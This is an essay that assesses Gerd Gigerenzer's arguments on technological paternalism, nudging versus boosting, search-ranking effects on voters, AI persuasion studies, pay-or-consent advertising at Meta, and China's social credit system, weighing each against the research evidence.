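# Gerd Gigerenzer on surveillance capitalism, technological paternalism and digital risk literacy

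## Gigerenzer and his case against technological paternalism

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who studies how people decide when they cannot know the odds. He is known for his research on heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information and can still match or beat elaborate calculation when the future is uncertain. He trained at LMU Munich and became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin in 1997, according to the career profile in LMU's *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025). Since 2008 he has directed the Harding Center for Risk Literacy, now part of the University of Potsdam. At the start of 2024 he became a vice-president of the European Research Council's Scientific Council, which sets the strategy of the EU's fund for basic research. His book on digital technology, *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, was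 first published in German translation as *Klick* in 2021, and the English original followed in March 2022.

The book argues with two camps at once. One expects technology to rescue people from their own poor judgement. The other expects a superintelligence, a machine that outdoes humans at everything, to wipe them out. Both camps assume that algorithms know better than people do, as Evan Nesterak writes in introducing Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview with Gigerenzer, and this is the assumption he attacks. His own worry is closer to hand: companies and governments record what people do and use the records to steer them, and most people go along with it. He had already put his name to the Digital Manifesto of 2015, a joint appeal for political decisions about big data, which appeared in English in 2017 as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big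 Data and Artificial Intelligence?*

### Three visions

Gigerenzer stated his position most briefly in a four-page essay, *Technik braucht Menschen, die sie beherrschen* (2017), or "Technology needs people who master it". It opens with three cases of people losing control. One of his doctoral students always writes with email open, and a reader can tell from the day's text where the interruptions came. An American schoolgirl checks messages while driving; at 80 kilometres an hour, she travels 44 metres without watching the road during a two-second glance. Undecided voters in India look up candidates on a search engine, unaware that somebody has rigged the order of the results.

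He then sets out three competing responses. One, technological paternalism, replaces human judgement with algorithms. The distracted student could enter the topic and a few key facts and have a program write the dissertation. Gigerenzer adds that this would also end the trouble with plagiarism, because plagiarism would become normal. In 2017 he called this scenario fiction. His real-life example was an app that logs a baby's feeds, weight and wet nappies. Newer apps compare the child with other users' children, so ordinary variation starts to worry the parents.

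Nudging means steering people towards an option by arranging how choices are presented, without forbidding any of them. Gigerenzer stresses that people often do not notice it, and he counts the rigged Indian search results as an example. He instead advocates risk literacy, the informed handling of health, money and modern technology. Digital risk literacy is the ability to benefit from digital technology without becoming dependent on it or being manipulated through it. The student, for instance, learned to open his email three times a day. Gigerenzer and his Max Planck colleagues, among them Ralph Hertwig, call the general approach boosting, which means improving people's ability to decide for themselves.

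Some skeptics think most people are incapable of this. Gigerenzer replies that similar skeptics doubted, some centuries ago, that most people would ever learn to read and write. The comparison is encouraging but a little too simple, because companies constantly redesign their digital services, while the alphabet stayed the same as schools taught it.

### From solutionism to paternalism

In an excerpt from the book, published online as *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), Gigerenzer traces technological paternalism to technological solutionism, the belief that every problem in society is a bug that an algorithm can fix. Anyone who believes this will want data on whatever the algorithm is supposed to fix, which ultimately means data on where people are, what they are doing and with whom. People then have to accept being recorded, trust those who hold the records to use them to improve the world, and follow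 the algorithms' advice. Gigerenzer calls the result "government by algorithms", which requires people to comply but does not require superintelligence.

Gigerenzer's main evidence is a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said the company's goal was to let users ask questions such as "What shall I do tomorrow" and "What job shall I take?" This is thin evidence, because it is one executive's ambition and a person who asks for advice has not yet handed over the decision. Gigerenzer went further when he retold the story to Behavioral Scientist. In his retelling, people receive instructions without asking, and Google also knows whom they should marry. A footnote in the excerpt gives him better support. It quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a serious scholar, as advising that one should replace humans with algorithms whenever possible, which is the position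 Gigerenzer opposes.

Gigerenzer does not want alarm about technology either. The excerpt mentions doctors who warned that train passengers would suffocate, and critics who thought radio would harm children because they needed rest, not jazz. He objects that talk of ever smarter machines never comes with a call for people to become smarter too.

### What better AI does to the argument

Gigerenzer's case against technological paternalism rests on a factual claim and a moral one. The factual claim is that algorithms predict people badly, so handing decisions to them is a mistake. The moral claim is that people should run their own lives, whether or not a machine would run them better. Gigerenzer moves freely between the two, but AI that predicted people better would weaken only the factual claim.

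The factual claim rests on what he calls the stable-world principle, which is that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, unchanging situations and poorly where human behaviour makes the future uncertain. In chess or Go the rules never change, so past games are a fair sample of future ones, and more data and a more complex model both help. Where conditions shift, a complex model also learns accidents of the past that will not recur, and a simple rule is less prone to this error. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Gigerenzer's examples of failure are Google's attempt to predict the flu, predictive policing, and software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. EconTalk's *Gerd Gigerenzer on How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* adds IBM's Watson computer, which won a television quiz and then disappointed at diagnosing cancer.

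Gigerenzer went further than the principle required when he told Behavioral Scientist that a deep neural network is a sophisticated form of regression, which fits a curve to data, and so will never become a superintelligence. He compared it to a car with a million horsepower, which is "still a car". But even if that description is correct, it doesn't limit what such a system can do. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can approximate an enormous range of behaviour, including much of what experts do when they answer questions.

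AI in late 2026 can do far more than Gigerenzer allowed in 2022. In 2017 he joked about a program that writes dissertations, and such programs are now ordinary products. The media scholar Gerhard Vowe objected early on that Gigerenzer underestimated AI's learning curve, and gave language processing as the example, in a review of *Klick* summarised by CAIS, a German institute for internet research. AI has also improved at tasks that involve dealing with people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found AI reliably more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human persuaders picked their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. In a test with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at winning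 donations for Save the Children.

That result contradicts the broad version of the stable-world principle, on which algorithms fail wherever human behaviour is involved. It may be compatible with the narrower version, because predicting what a particular person will do is a different task from writing, arguing or answering well. Whether a defendant reoffends next year depends on things that have not happened yet, such as losing a job or making a new friend, and a model cannot find these in the case file however well it reasons. Persuasion does not need this kind of foresight. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage to how quickly it brings in large amounts of information; after coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with more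 than 42,000 British participants, in which tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and demographics added little. Gigerenzer may therefore be right that algorithms forecast individuals poorly, but that would be less reassuring than he supposed, since a company can change opinions without forecasting what any individual will do.

Gigerenzer's moral claim does not depend on how accurate the algorithms are, because even a bad algorithm can control people. When people simply follow its recommendations, he writes, "the paternalists have won", however inferior the product. He finds the psychologist B. F. Skinner a better guide to the present than Orwell's *1984*, because people under this sort of control mostly enjoy it. Skinner held that outside rewards shape behaviour and that freedom is an illusion.

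Better AI makes Gigerenzer's moral claim more pressing and his remedy harder to apply. While the advice is poor, people have a selfish reason to keep deciding for themselves. Once it is good, the only reason left is the value of making one's own decisions, which many people will give up for convenience. It can also be reasonable to let a competent adviser decide, as patients do every day. Gigerenzer can accept this because he asks for informed choice, in which a person understands "what's behind the doors". But users can hardly check an adviser that knows more than they do about nearly everything, and his writings of 2017 and 2022, in which he assumes that machines have visible weaknesses, offer little help with this.

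### Steering voters without their knowledge

The rigged search results are the most alarming of Gigerenzer's cases, and other researchers have checked them closely. He writes that such manipulation raises the favoured candidate's share of the vote among the undecided by an estimated 20 percentage points. The claim is based on an experiment that the American psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published in 2015. Epstein (2023) reprints the paper in full in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate.

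During India's parliamentary election of 2014, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 English-speaking voters who had not yet voted and said they were undecided. Each person said which of three candidates they would choose, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and then answered again. Everyone had access to the same pages, but the order of the results favoured Rahul Gandhi for a randomly chosen third of the participants, Arvind Kejriwal for another third, and Narendra Modi for the rest. People searched for four and a half minutes on average.

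| Rankings favoured | People in group | Chose that candidate before | Chose that candidate after | Change as share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | 709 | 115 | 144 | +4.1 points |
| Kejriwal | 688 | 183 | 199 | +2.3 points |
| Modi | 753 | 430 | 462 | +4.2 points |
| All three | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | +3.6 points |

Epstein and Robertson divided the 77 extra supporters by the original 728 and reported an increase of 10.6%. This is the growth in the favoured candidates' support relative to its starting level. As a share of all participants, the gain was 3.6 percentage points. The relative increase rose to 19.8% only when they excluded 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search company would know not to show such people biased results. The paper's summary gives shifts of "20% or more", and Gigerenzer presented a number of that size as percentage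 points. The mistake is awkward because he and three colleagues criticise other people's misleading figures in a series called "Bad Statistic of the Month".

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, a critique for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, recalculated the Indian data and put the real effect at 2 to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. She also showed that with three candidates Epstein and Robertson's measure can exceed 100%, so it cannot be a share of voters. Larger numbers in the same paper come from Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they had barely heard of, a situation in which almost any information would have an effect. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* adds that not every voter uses a search engine to study candidates, and that newspapers have always taken sides. Epstein and Robertson had argued that newspapers differ because they compete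 with each other, while one company handles most searches in most countries.

There is little doubt that an effect exists. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, lists many full or partial confirmations. A shift of a few points could also matter, since by Epstein and Robertson's count nearly a quarter of national elections end with a margin under 3%. It is less clear that the shift would last until polling day, and they concede that it might fade within hours. Their most quoted figure, that 99.5% of the Indian participants noticed nothing, comes from a vague question about whether anything in the rankings had bothered people. They chose that question to avoid suggesting bias, and they admit that it probably missed some people who had noticed.

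In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported a much longer test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation openly meant to persuade. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

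This is evidence against the idea that hidden steering is especially powerful, at least in chatbots and on one policy. But the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about it, so the groups also differed in how much argument they met. The result therefore does not show that secrecy weakens an argument. The Indian voters' situation was more like the open conversation, because the researchers had asked them to sit down and read about the candidates. Simon concludes more generally that attention is scarcer than persuasive skill. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside the laboratory as large as those in it, and found no evidence of them. On present evidence, Gigerenzer's remote-controlled voter is an exaggeration, though companies that already hold people's attention are the most likely exception.

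Research in the same field gives his preferred remedy some support. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on each of 60 British policy issues, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson helped protect people. The search experiments give the remedy less support. In the large American one, the 120 people who noticed the bias moved towards the favoured candidate at least as much as the 1,280 who did not. The two groups were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that noticing the bias protected people.

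### The case for nudging

Defenders of nudging can fairly say that Gigerenzer's example, secretly promoting a politician, is a poor one. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word with their 2008 book *Nudge*, meant changes that leave every option open and make people better off by their own judgment. Secretly promoting a politician fails the second condition, and most advocates of nudging would call it manipulation. They also argue that no arrangement is neutral. A search engine has to put something first and a form has to have some default, so designers influence people whether or not they intend to, and might as well do it helpfully. Nobody has time to become competent in pensions, cancer screening and privacy settings all at once, and a good default also helps people who never take a course in risk literacy.

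Gigerenzer's answer concerns who arranges people's choices. He told Behavioral Scientist that nudges in health care often serve political or commercial interests while patients remain misinformed about screening and vaccination. A default also doesn't make people more capable, so they still depend on the good will of whoever sets it. This is a strong argument against companies that earn more the longer people stay, but a weaker one against, say, a public pension scheme with an openly disclosed default and an easy exit. Gigerenzer also grants in the same interview that some paternalism will always be necessary. His doctoral student's cure was a rearranged environment too, but the student arranged it. Who chose the nudge and whether the person can see and undo it seem to matter more here than the choice between nudging and boosting.

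### The owners

By 2025 Gigerenzer had shifted his emphasis from algorithms to the people who own them. He told LMU that talk of an all-powerful superintelligence often serves to attract attention and distract from actual problems, and that the real danger comes from the "ultrarich billionaires" who control AI. His example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had claimed that a genocide of white people was under way in South Africa. By Gigerenzer's account, when users asked Grok whether this was true, it gave an answer based on public statistics that contradicted Musk, but the next day it gave the opposite answer.

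The example supports his moral claim well because it does not depend on AI being weak. A more capable and more trusted chatbot would give its owner more influence. The example also shows a limit on that influence, since users caught the reversal within a day, though a slower, subtler change would have been harder to spot. It does not work as an argument against worrying about superintelligence. An owner could change a chatbot's answers overnight in 2025, but owners may not keep such control over much more capable systems. A person can reasonably fear both what billionaires will do with AI and that they will lose control of it.

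## Free services paid for with data, and the proposal to pay with money

Gigerenzer traces much of what technology companies do to their users back to how they earn money. He accepts that the internet has become commercial and sees some benefit in that, but he objects to personalised advertising, which he calls the internet's "original sin". The phrase comes from Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar who invented the pop-up ad and later apologised for it.

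Gigerenzer explains the problem with a story. In the version he told Behavioral Scientist, a coffee house in Prague starts serving free coffee. Everybody goes there, and all the other coffee houses go bankrupt. The customers no longer have a choice, but they meet their friends and have a nice time. Microphones on the tables and cameras on the walls record every word, and the owner sends the recordings off for analysis. The room is also full of salespeople who keep interrupting the guests to offer them personalized products.

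In Gigerenzer's coffeehouse analogy, the free coffee stands for a social network or search engine. The bankrupt rivals are services that charged money or never attracted enough users. Once everyone's friends are on one platform, a new one has little to offer. The microphones and cameras stand for the tracking of what people click, write and search for, and the salespeople stand for the ads. Since advertisers pay for the coffee, the owner has more reason to please the advertisers than the guests. Gigerenzer proposes a return to "a real coffeehouse", where guests pay for their coffee with money.

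The story describes the owner's incentives fairly, but it makes the price look easier to notice than it is. Researchers at the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) point out that someone who sells a good no longer has it, whereas someone who hands over data usually still does. Because they don't lose the data, people who pay with it have little sense of having spent anything.

### Likes and the news feed

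An advertiser selling prams will pay more to reach expectant parents than everybody. To find them, a platform needs records of what its users read, buy and search for. The platform also earns more the longer people stay, because it can show them more ads and record more of what they do. It therefore has a reason to recommend whatever keeps them there. Gigerenzer says people reach about 75% of the YouTube videos they watch through recommendations, and that these become increasingly extreme. Researchers dispute how often YouTube leads people to extreme material.

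Gigerenzer's main example is Facebook's news feed. He told LMU that Facebook was fairly relaxed in 2004, when people looked at their friends' pages every so often. Advertisers wanted more activity, he said, so the company introduced a feed that turned private messages into something for mass consumption. Hundreds of thousands of users protested, but Facebook went ahead anyway. In his account, the desire for likes then replaced personal privacy. He compresses the history, since the feed arrived in 2006 and the like button in 2009, and the advertisers' role is his own interpretation. The protest still matters to his argument because many users objected to losing privacy and then got used to it.

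Gigerenzer uses B. F. Skinner's work to explain why users stayed. In Skinner's experiments, animals that got food for only some lever presses kept pressing much longer after the food stopped than animals that had got food every time. Psychologists call rewarding only some responses intermittent reinforcement. Likes and kind comments also come only sometimes and without warning, so people keep checking for them. Gigerenzer says people would stop caring if every visit brought one.

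Nobody has to force the guests into the free coffee house, which is also why Gigerenzer prefers Skinner to *1984* as a guide. He adds that Skinner, who hoped that conditioning children would rid the world of war and famine, might have disliked the use of conditioning to sell more ads.

The comparison explains some habits well, especially those people regret, such as scrolling for an hour and remembering none of it. It is less convincing as an account of all platform use. Someone who opens Instagram to see a niece's wedding photos gets what she came for, and Gigerenzer's remark to LMU that "a whole generation is being conditioned" hardly accounts for this kind of use.

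### Surveillance capitalism without good predictions

The usual name for this economy, surveillance capitalism, comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a former professor at Harvard Business School, who described it in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). On her account, companies record far more about people than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to businesses. Since the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, the companies move from watching people to steering them. Zuboff also draws heavily on Skinner, and she too thinks Orwell's Big Brother is the wrong comparison.

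Gigerenzer shares Zuboff's alarm about surveillance but is much less impressed by companies' predictions. The stable-world principle leads him to think companies oversell them. The two also disagree about remedies. In *Making the digital world ours* (2025), an editorial for the European Research Council, Gigerenzer calls for business models that "place data ownership in the hands of users". Zuboff rejects data ownership because it would legitimize data collection that she thinks should not happen at all.

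Gigerenzer can hold without contradiction that algorithms predict individuals badly and that surveillance is profitable, because advertising can work with very poor predictions. Suppose that one in a thousand people who see an ad for running shoes buys a pair, and that tracking raises this to two in a thousand. A forecast that any particular viewer will buy is still wrong 998 times out of a thousand, but the ad is now worth twice as much to the shoe company. A judge could do great harm with a forecast that bad, but an advertiser who uses it still wastes slightly less money than before.

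The quality of the predictions does matter for his further claim that personalised advertising is "unnecessary". If tracking adds little, companies could give it up without losing much revenue. This seems to be roughly true of the press. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb estimates in its *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) that advertising based on personal data brings in 5% or less of newspaper and magazine revenue on average. But publishers also sell subscriptions and printed copies, whereas Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gets about 97% of its revenue from ads.

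### What people say they would pay

Gigerenzer told LMU that if users paid with money, social media would most likely become "more social and relaxed again". A rough price can be estimated from Meta's advertising revenue, which it reported as about $196 billion for 2025. About 3.58 billion people a day used at least one of its apps that December, so the revenue comes to about $55 per person a year, or $4.60 a month (about four euros). The figure for a German user would be higher, because advertisers pay more to reach people in rich countries.

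Most Germans say they would not pay such a fee, according to a survey on attitudes to risk that the Harding Center designed and analysed for the insurer ERGO. ERGO (2019) and ERGO (2022) each cover 3,200 adults from an online consumer panel, 200 from each of Germany's sixteen states. The answers are weighted by age, income, education and other characteristics. The 2019 question was how many euros people would pay at most to stop all providers from collecting their data and passing it on. The 2022 question mentioned only social media providers.

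| Most that people would pay per month | 2019 (any provider) | 2022 (social media) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 72% |
| Up to €5 | 18% | 19% |
| €6 to €10 | 5% | 6% |
| More than €10 | 2% | 2% |
| Nothing, ages 18 to 30 | 62% | 56% |
| Nothing, over 60 | 84% | 81% |

The change in wording could explain the small difference between the two years, so these numbers are not good evidence that Germans are becoming more open to the idea. The age gap is large in both surveys.

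Gigerenzer sees such results as a privacy paradox, a gap between people's stated concern for their data and their unwillingness to pay or act to protect it. In 2022, 44% of respondents counted the loss of data protection among the greatest dangers of digital technology, while 72% would pay nothing. From these figures, the share who were both worried and unwilling to pay could be anywhere from 16% to 44%. Among the youngest respondents, 45% were worried and 44% would pay something, so there may be no paradox in that group. People over 60 were the least willing to pay and also the least worried. The percentages also include adults who use no social media and so have nothing to pay for.

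A smaller German-language survey had similar results. It asked 210 volunteers, about half of them university graduates, whether they would pay for social media in return for better privacy, a design that is not meant to keep them online, and less fake news. About 21% were willing, 29% were undecided and nearly half were unwilling. The average offer was €2.22 a month, about half the price worked out above.

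These answers suggest that a voluntary switch to payment would fail financially. If 28% of Meta's users would pay something, the same share as among Germans, and everyone else left, each remaining user would have to pay about $16 a month to replace the advertising revenue. Only 2% of Germans said they would pay more than ten euros. Meta makes large profits, so it could manage on less, but the network would also be less valuable to the remaining users after most members had left.

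### Would people rather be tracked?

noyb's *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025) describes an experiment that noyb commissioned to distinguish unwillingness to pay from indifference to tracking. According to CADE's *noyb study finds users prefer non-tracking options when genuinely available*, it was an online experiment with 510 participants in Austria. When asked openly, only about two in ten agreed with companies collecting and analysing their data. When they had to choose between paying and consenting to tracking, about nine in ten consented. When the researchers added a free version with ads but no tracking, seven in ten chose that. It made no difference whether the site was a social network or a newspaper.

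The participants paid no real money, and noyb had an interest in the result because it campaigns against the two-way choice. People can also be expected to prefer more privacy when it is free. Even so, the experiment undermines the common reading of the privacy paradox, which is that people who will not pay for privacy do not really want it. Most of these participants wanted privacy and thought it should be free.

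In November 2023 Meta ran a version of this test on real customers. European users of Facebook and Instagram had to either accept personalised ads or pay for a version without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. A year later Meta lowered the prices to €5.99 and €7.99. It does not appear to have published the number of subscribers. noyb puts the consent rate for pay-or-consent systems in general at up to 99.9%, but this figure is not specific to Meta.

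The European Commission objected under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. The law requires Meta to get users' free consent before combining their personal data from different sources for advertising, and to offer those who refuse an equivalent service that uses less data. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission found that Meta had offered no equivalent free alternative and that its fee was too high to leave users a meaningful choice. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) explains that the fine covered only the period from March 2024, when the law became binding, to November 2024, when Meta changed its model.

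In November 2024, Meta introduced a free option with "less personalised" ads, including ad breaks that interrupt browsing. Users reached it only after turning down the subscription and then passing a screen that said they were "all set". The European consumer federation BEUC thinks most people stopped at that screen (*Users Still Stuck in the Mud*, 2026). In December 2025, Meta agreed to present the choice more clearly from January 2026. The European Commission welcomed this as the first such choice on Meta's networks (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). The Commission said it would monitor the new model and no longer mentioned daily fines, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Meta’s pledge to use less personal data for ads gets EU nod* (2025).

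BEUC was not satisfied when it examined the new screens in January 2026. The misleading screen had gone, but the less personalised option still came after the decision about paying. Meta described this option mainly by its drawbacks, and probably left people on full personalisation if that had been their earlier setting. In March 2026 BEUC asked the Commission to impose the daily fines after all. BEUC is an advocacy group, but its point about defaults is persuasive, because people who had never seen the third option could hardly have rejected it. On the other side, Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, finds it striking that the Commission is willing to ignore the economic pain it causes the companies.

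Meta's subscription is a poor test of Gigerenzer's proposal because Meta set the price and designed the screens that presented the choice, and it had strong reasons to want people to choose tracking.

### What the money would buy

Customers in a real coffee house pay for the coffee, whereas Meta's subscribers pay to reduce the surveillance on a service they already had. noyb draws the same distinction between paying for a service, as people do with Netflix, and paying a "privacy fee". The question in the ERGO surveys was also about a privacy fee. People may refuse to pay one on principle, as they might refuse to pay a neighbour to stop reading their letters, and still be willing to pay for a good social network that never tracked anyone.

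Many Europeans would go further and say that privacy is a right, so nobody should have to buy it. Bruegel's researchers say the legal default is that companies may not track people and share their data without their informed consent. Gigerenzer's language sometimes suggests a different view. The slides for his lecture *Sind wir risikokompetent*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), quote Zuckerman's appeal that it is time to pay for privacy. But Gigerenzer does not want to leave privacy to consumer choice alone. In the 2025 editorial he asks for "not just regulation, but a shift in mindset", and he praises the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a significant step. His position is more defensible when payment funds a service under rules that protect everyone, including those who pay nothing.

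Poorer users are a harder problem for his proposal. Six euros a month is a small expense for a German professional, but many people use several services, and even four euros a month, the worldwide average worked out above, would be a serious expense in much of the world. Advertising lets rich users subsidise poor ones, since both get the same service and advertisers pay far more to reach the rich. A company could charge by country or income, but it would then need to know more about its users, and some people would still stop using the service.

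Payment does not guarantee privacy either. Two of Gigerenzer's examples of surveillance are products people bought: smart TVs that may record conversations in the living room, and Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded what children told it. According to BEUC, Meta promises subscribers only that it will not use their information for ads, not that it will stop collecting it. Subscribers also keep the same feed with the same likes. A company that no longer sells attention has less reason to hold people for hours, but it still wants subscribers to form a habit, because those who rarely visit tend to cancel. Regulators can deal with the design directly. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission found Facebook and Instagram in violation of the Digital Services Act for addictive features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

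Guests stay in Gigerenzer's coffee house partly because everyone they know is there, so a paid coffee house next door would be empty at first. One person's decision to pay changes little, because their friends are still under the microphones and may be talking about them. Charging money instead of collecting data would help far more if a whole platform switched at once, but a company is unlikely to do this unless a law or a serious competitor forces it to.

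Ads that don't use personal data avoid several of these difficulties. A site can show ads for running shoes next to an article about marathons without knowing who is reading. Poorer users keep their access, nobody pays a privacy fee, and most of noyb's participants preferred this option. Gigerenzer could accept such ads, because his "original sin" was personalised advertising. They would not address his complaint about the news feed, though, since a platform that shows everybody the same ads still earns more when people scroll for longer. Fixing that would require either the paid services he proposes or stricter European rules on design, and the surveys give little reason to expect that people will choose paid services on their own.

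## Social credit in China and personal scoring in Germany

Advertisers use personal data to choose which ads people see. Lenders, landlords and insurers use it to decide who gets a loan, a flat or a cheaper policy, often relying on a single number. Germany's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV), which advises the federal government, defines scoring as assigning a person a number to predict or steer that person's behaviour. Gigerenzer was a member of the council until 2018, and he and the economist Gert G. Wagner led the work on its report *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* (2018), which is about making scoring fair to consumers.

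Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018), in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz*, an article drawn from the report, point out that scoring is not new. School grades, chess ratings and the penalty points that German drivers collect for traffic offences are all scores. People accept these because they can see how the scores are produced. The article calls scoring sensible in principle if it is open, well tested and improves behaviour. It rejects a super-score, which merges data or scores from separate areas of a person's life, such as credit, health and driving.

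### How a super-score would arise

A company that wanted to build a super-score would need data from many sources. It could buy the data from brokers such as the American company Acxiom, which gives each person a 13-digit number and links it to data on their household, finances and purchases. By its own account, Acxiom had data on 44 million Germans in 2013. Gigerenzer later told Behavioral Scientist that the figure was about 50 million, with up to 3,000 data points.

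The company would then have to link anonymous records to particular people, which is easier than it sounds. According to SVRV, postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87% of Americans. In 2016 reporters at the German broadcaster NDR obtained a data broker's browsing records for about three million Germans and traced some of them to named individuals.

The last steps are to merge everything into one number and attach rewards and penalties to it. Businesses already use some scores far outside their original purpose. American car insurers use credit records to set premiums, and in a 2012 survey of 430 employers, 47% checked applicants' credit before hiring. Someone who misses a card payment can therefore be turned down for a job that has nothing to do with borrowing.

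A super-score would probably contain many errors. Even Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, sometimes fails to recognise people who have moved house and starts a new file with no credit history. Gigerenzer and colleagues estimate that Schufa calculates about 430,000 scores a year partly from address and age because it has no credit history for the person. But errors would not necessarily stop anyone from using a super-score.

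### China's system

Gigerenzer's example of a super-score is China's social credit system. According to the 2018 article, the government was developing it with Alibaba, Tencent and other companies, and would assign every citizen a score by 2020. About 40 regions were testing their own versions, and the Communist Party would choose the most effective one for the whole country. In 2022 he told Behavioral Scientist that the score could include any data the authorities could get. Buying baby products raised it, while buying certain video games or searching for "Dalai Lama" lowered it. People with high scores might get hospital treatment sooner. He called this total control in the manner of Skinner.

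Researchers describe a much less unified system than Gigerenzer does. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, updated in May 2022, draws on roughly 2,500 official documents and contradicts most of his description.

| Gigerenzer's description | What MERICS found |
|---|---|
| Every citizen gets one score | No national score exists, and the original plan did not include one; agencies keep files on whether people and companies obey the law |
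| The government builds the system with technology companies | The government excluded them; Alibaba's Sesame Credit is a separate commercial score |
| Jaywalking and video games cost points | The city of Weihai dropped jaywalking data, and Suzhou's plan to penalise gamers came to nothing |
| Political attitudes count towards the score | Other security systems carry out political surveillance |

The harshest penalties come from blacklists. In 28 model cities, the authorities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, about 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries concerned people who could afford to pay their loans or court-ordered fines but had refused. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* puts the number of blacklisted citizens at ten million or more. Depending on the list, they may be unable to fly or take high-speed trains,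 or lose loans and professional qualifications.

Gigerenzer said that tens of thousands of people could not buy plane tickets because their scores were too low. The real number was probably much higher. These people were barred because they were on a list, usually for an unpaid debt, and not because of a score calculated from their shopping and internet searches.

Some cities do give residents scores, through schemes that MERICS compares to airline loyalty programmes. Joining is voluntary, and the central government has banned punishments for low scores. About 15% of residents had activated an account in Hangzhou, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu.

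The real system can still be cruel and arbitrary. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. Some state schools turned away children whose parents were on the debtors' list, so Gigerenzer was right that a parent's record can affect a child's schooling. But officials made these decisions, often with little more than spreadsheets. MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring programmes, and says the police's camera networks and databases are far more invasive. Gigerenzer has good reason to fear digital control by the Chinese state, but social credit is a poor example of it.

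His forecast for 2020 was common at the time. Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2018), a press release, also said that a central system would assess all citizens from 2020. He repeated most of the description in 2022, which is harder to excuse. The Wire China (2023) called the system "more dysfunctional than dystopian" and quoted the political scientist Genia Kostka, who said that even China's very capable local governments find it almost impossible to score individual citizens.

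China has since concentrated on companies. The government published a draft social credit law in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Rules that let companies apply to have bad records removed took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *Corporate Reputation in China* by the law firm CMS. That spring the State Council released its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which CMS describes as a gradual move towards one unified evaluation. China is building something like a national rating for businesses rather than individuals. The state magazine Beijing Review reported that the number of individuals on the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of defaulters fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade.

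### What Chinese internet users approved of

In early 2018 Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved, as she describes in MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*. More than 80% used a commercial system, most often Sesame Credit, but only 7% said they were in a government pilot. Of the 43% who lived in a place with such a pilot, only 11% knew they were part of it. That is less than 5% of the whole sample, so about a third of those who said they were in a government pilot apparently lived somewhere without one.

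Kostka warns that people under an authoritarian government may answer cautiously. Still, half the respondents approved strongly, and her 15 interviews also suggested approval. Many saw the systems as protection against food scandals and fraud, or enjoyed perks such as hiring a bicycle without a deposit.

Gigerenzer and colleagues cite this survey as showing that about 80% of Chinese citizens approve of "the super-score", but it doesn't show that, because most respondents knew only commercial systems. The survey better fits Gigerenzer's worry about the West, since it shows people happily accepting a score that is voluntary and brings small benefits. Even so, Freie Universität Berlin reports that 18% had changed what they posted online because of the score and removed contacts who might harm their rating.

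### A super-score by consent

In 2018 Gigerenzer and his co-authors saw no danger that the German state would build a system of total surveillance. They expected companies to create a super-score for profit, with their customers' agreement. They argued that European law forbids companies to re-identify people in anonymous data, but that the ban does not protect people who consent to having their data linked.

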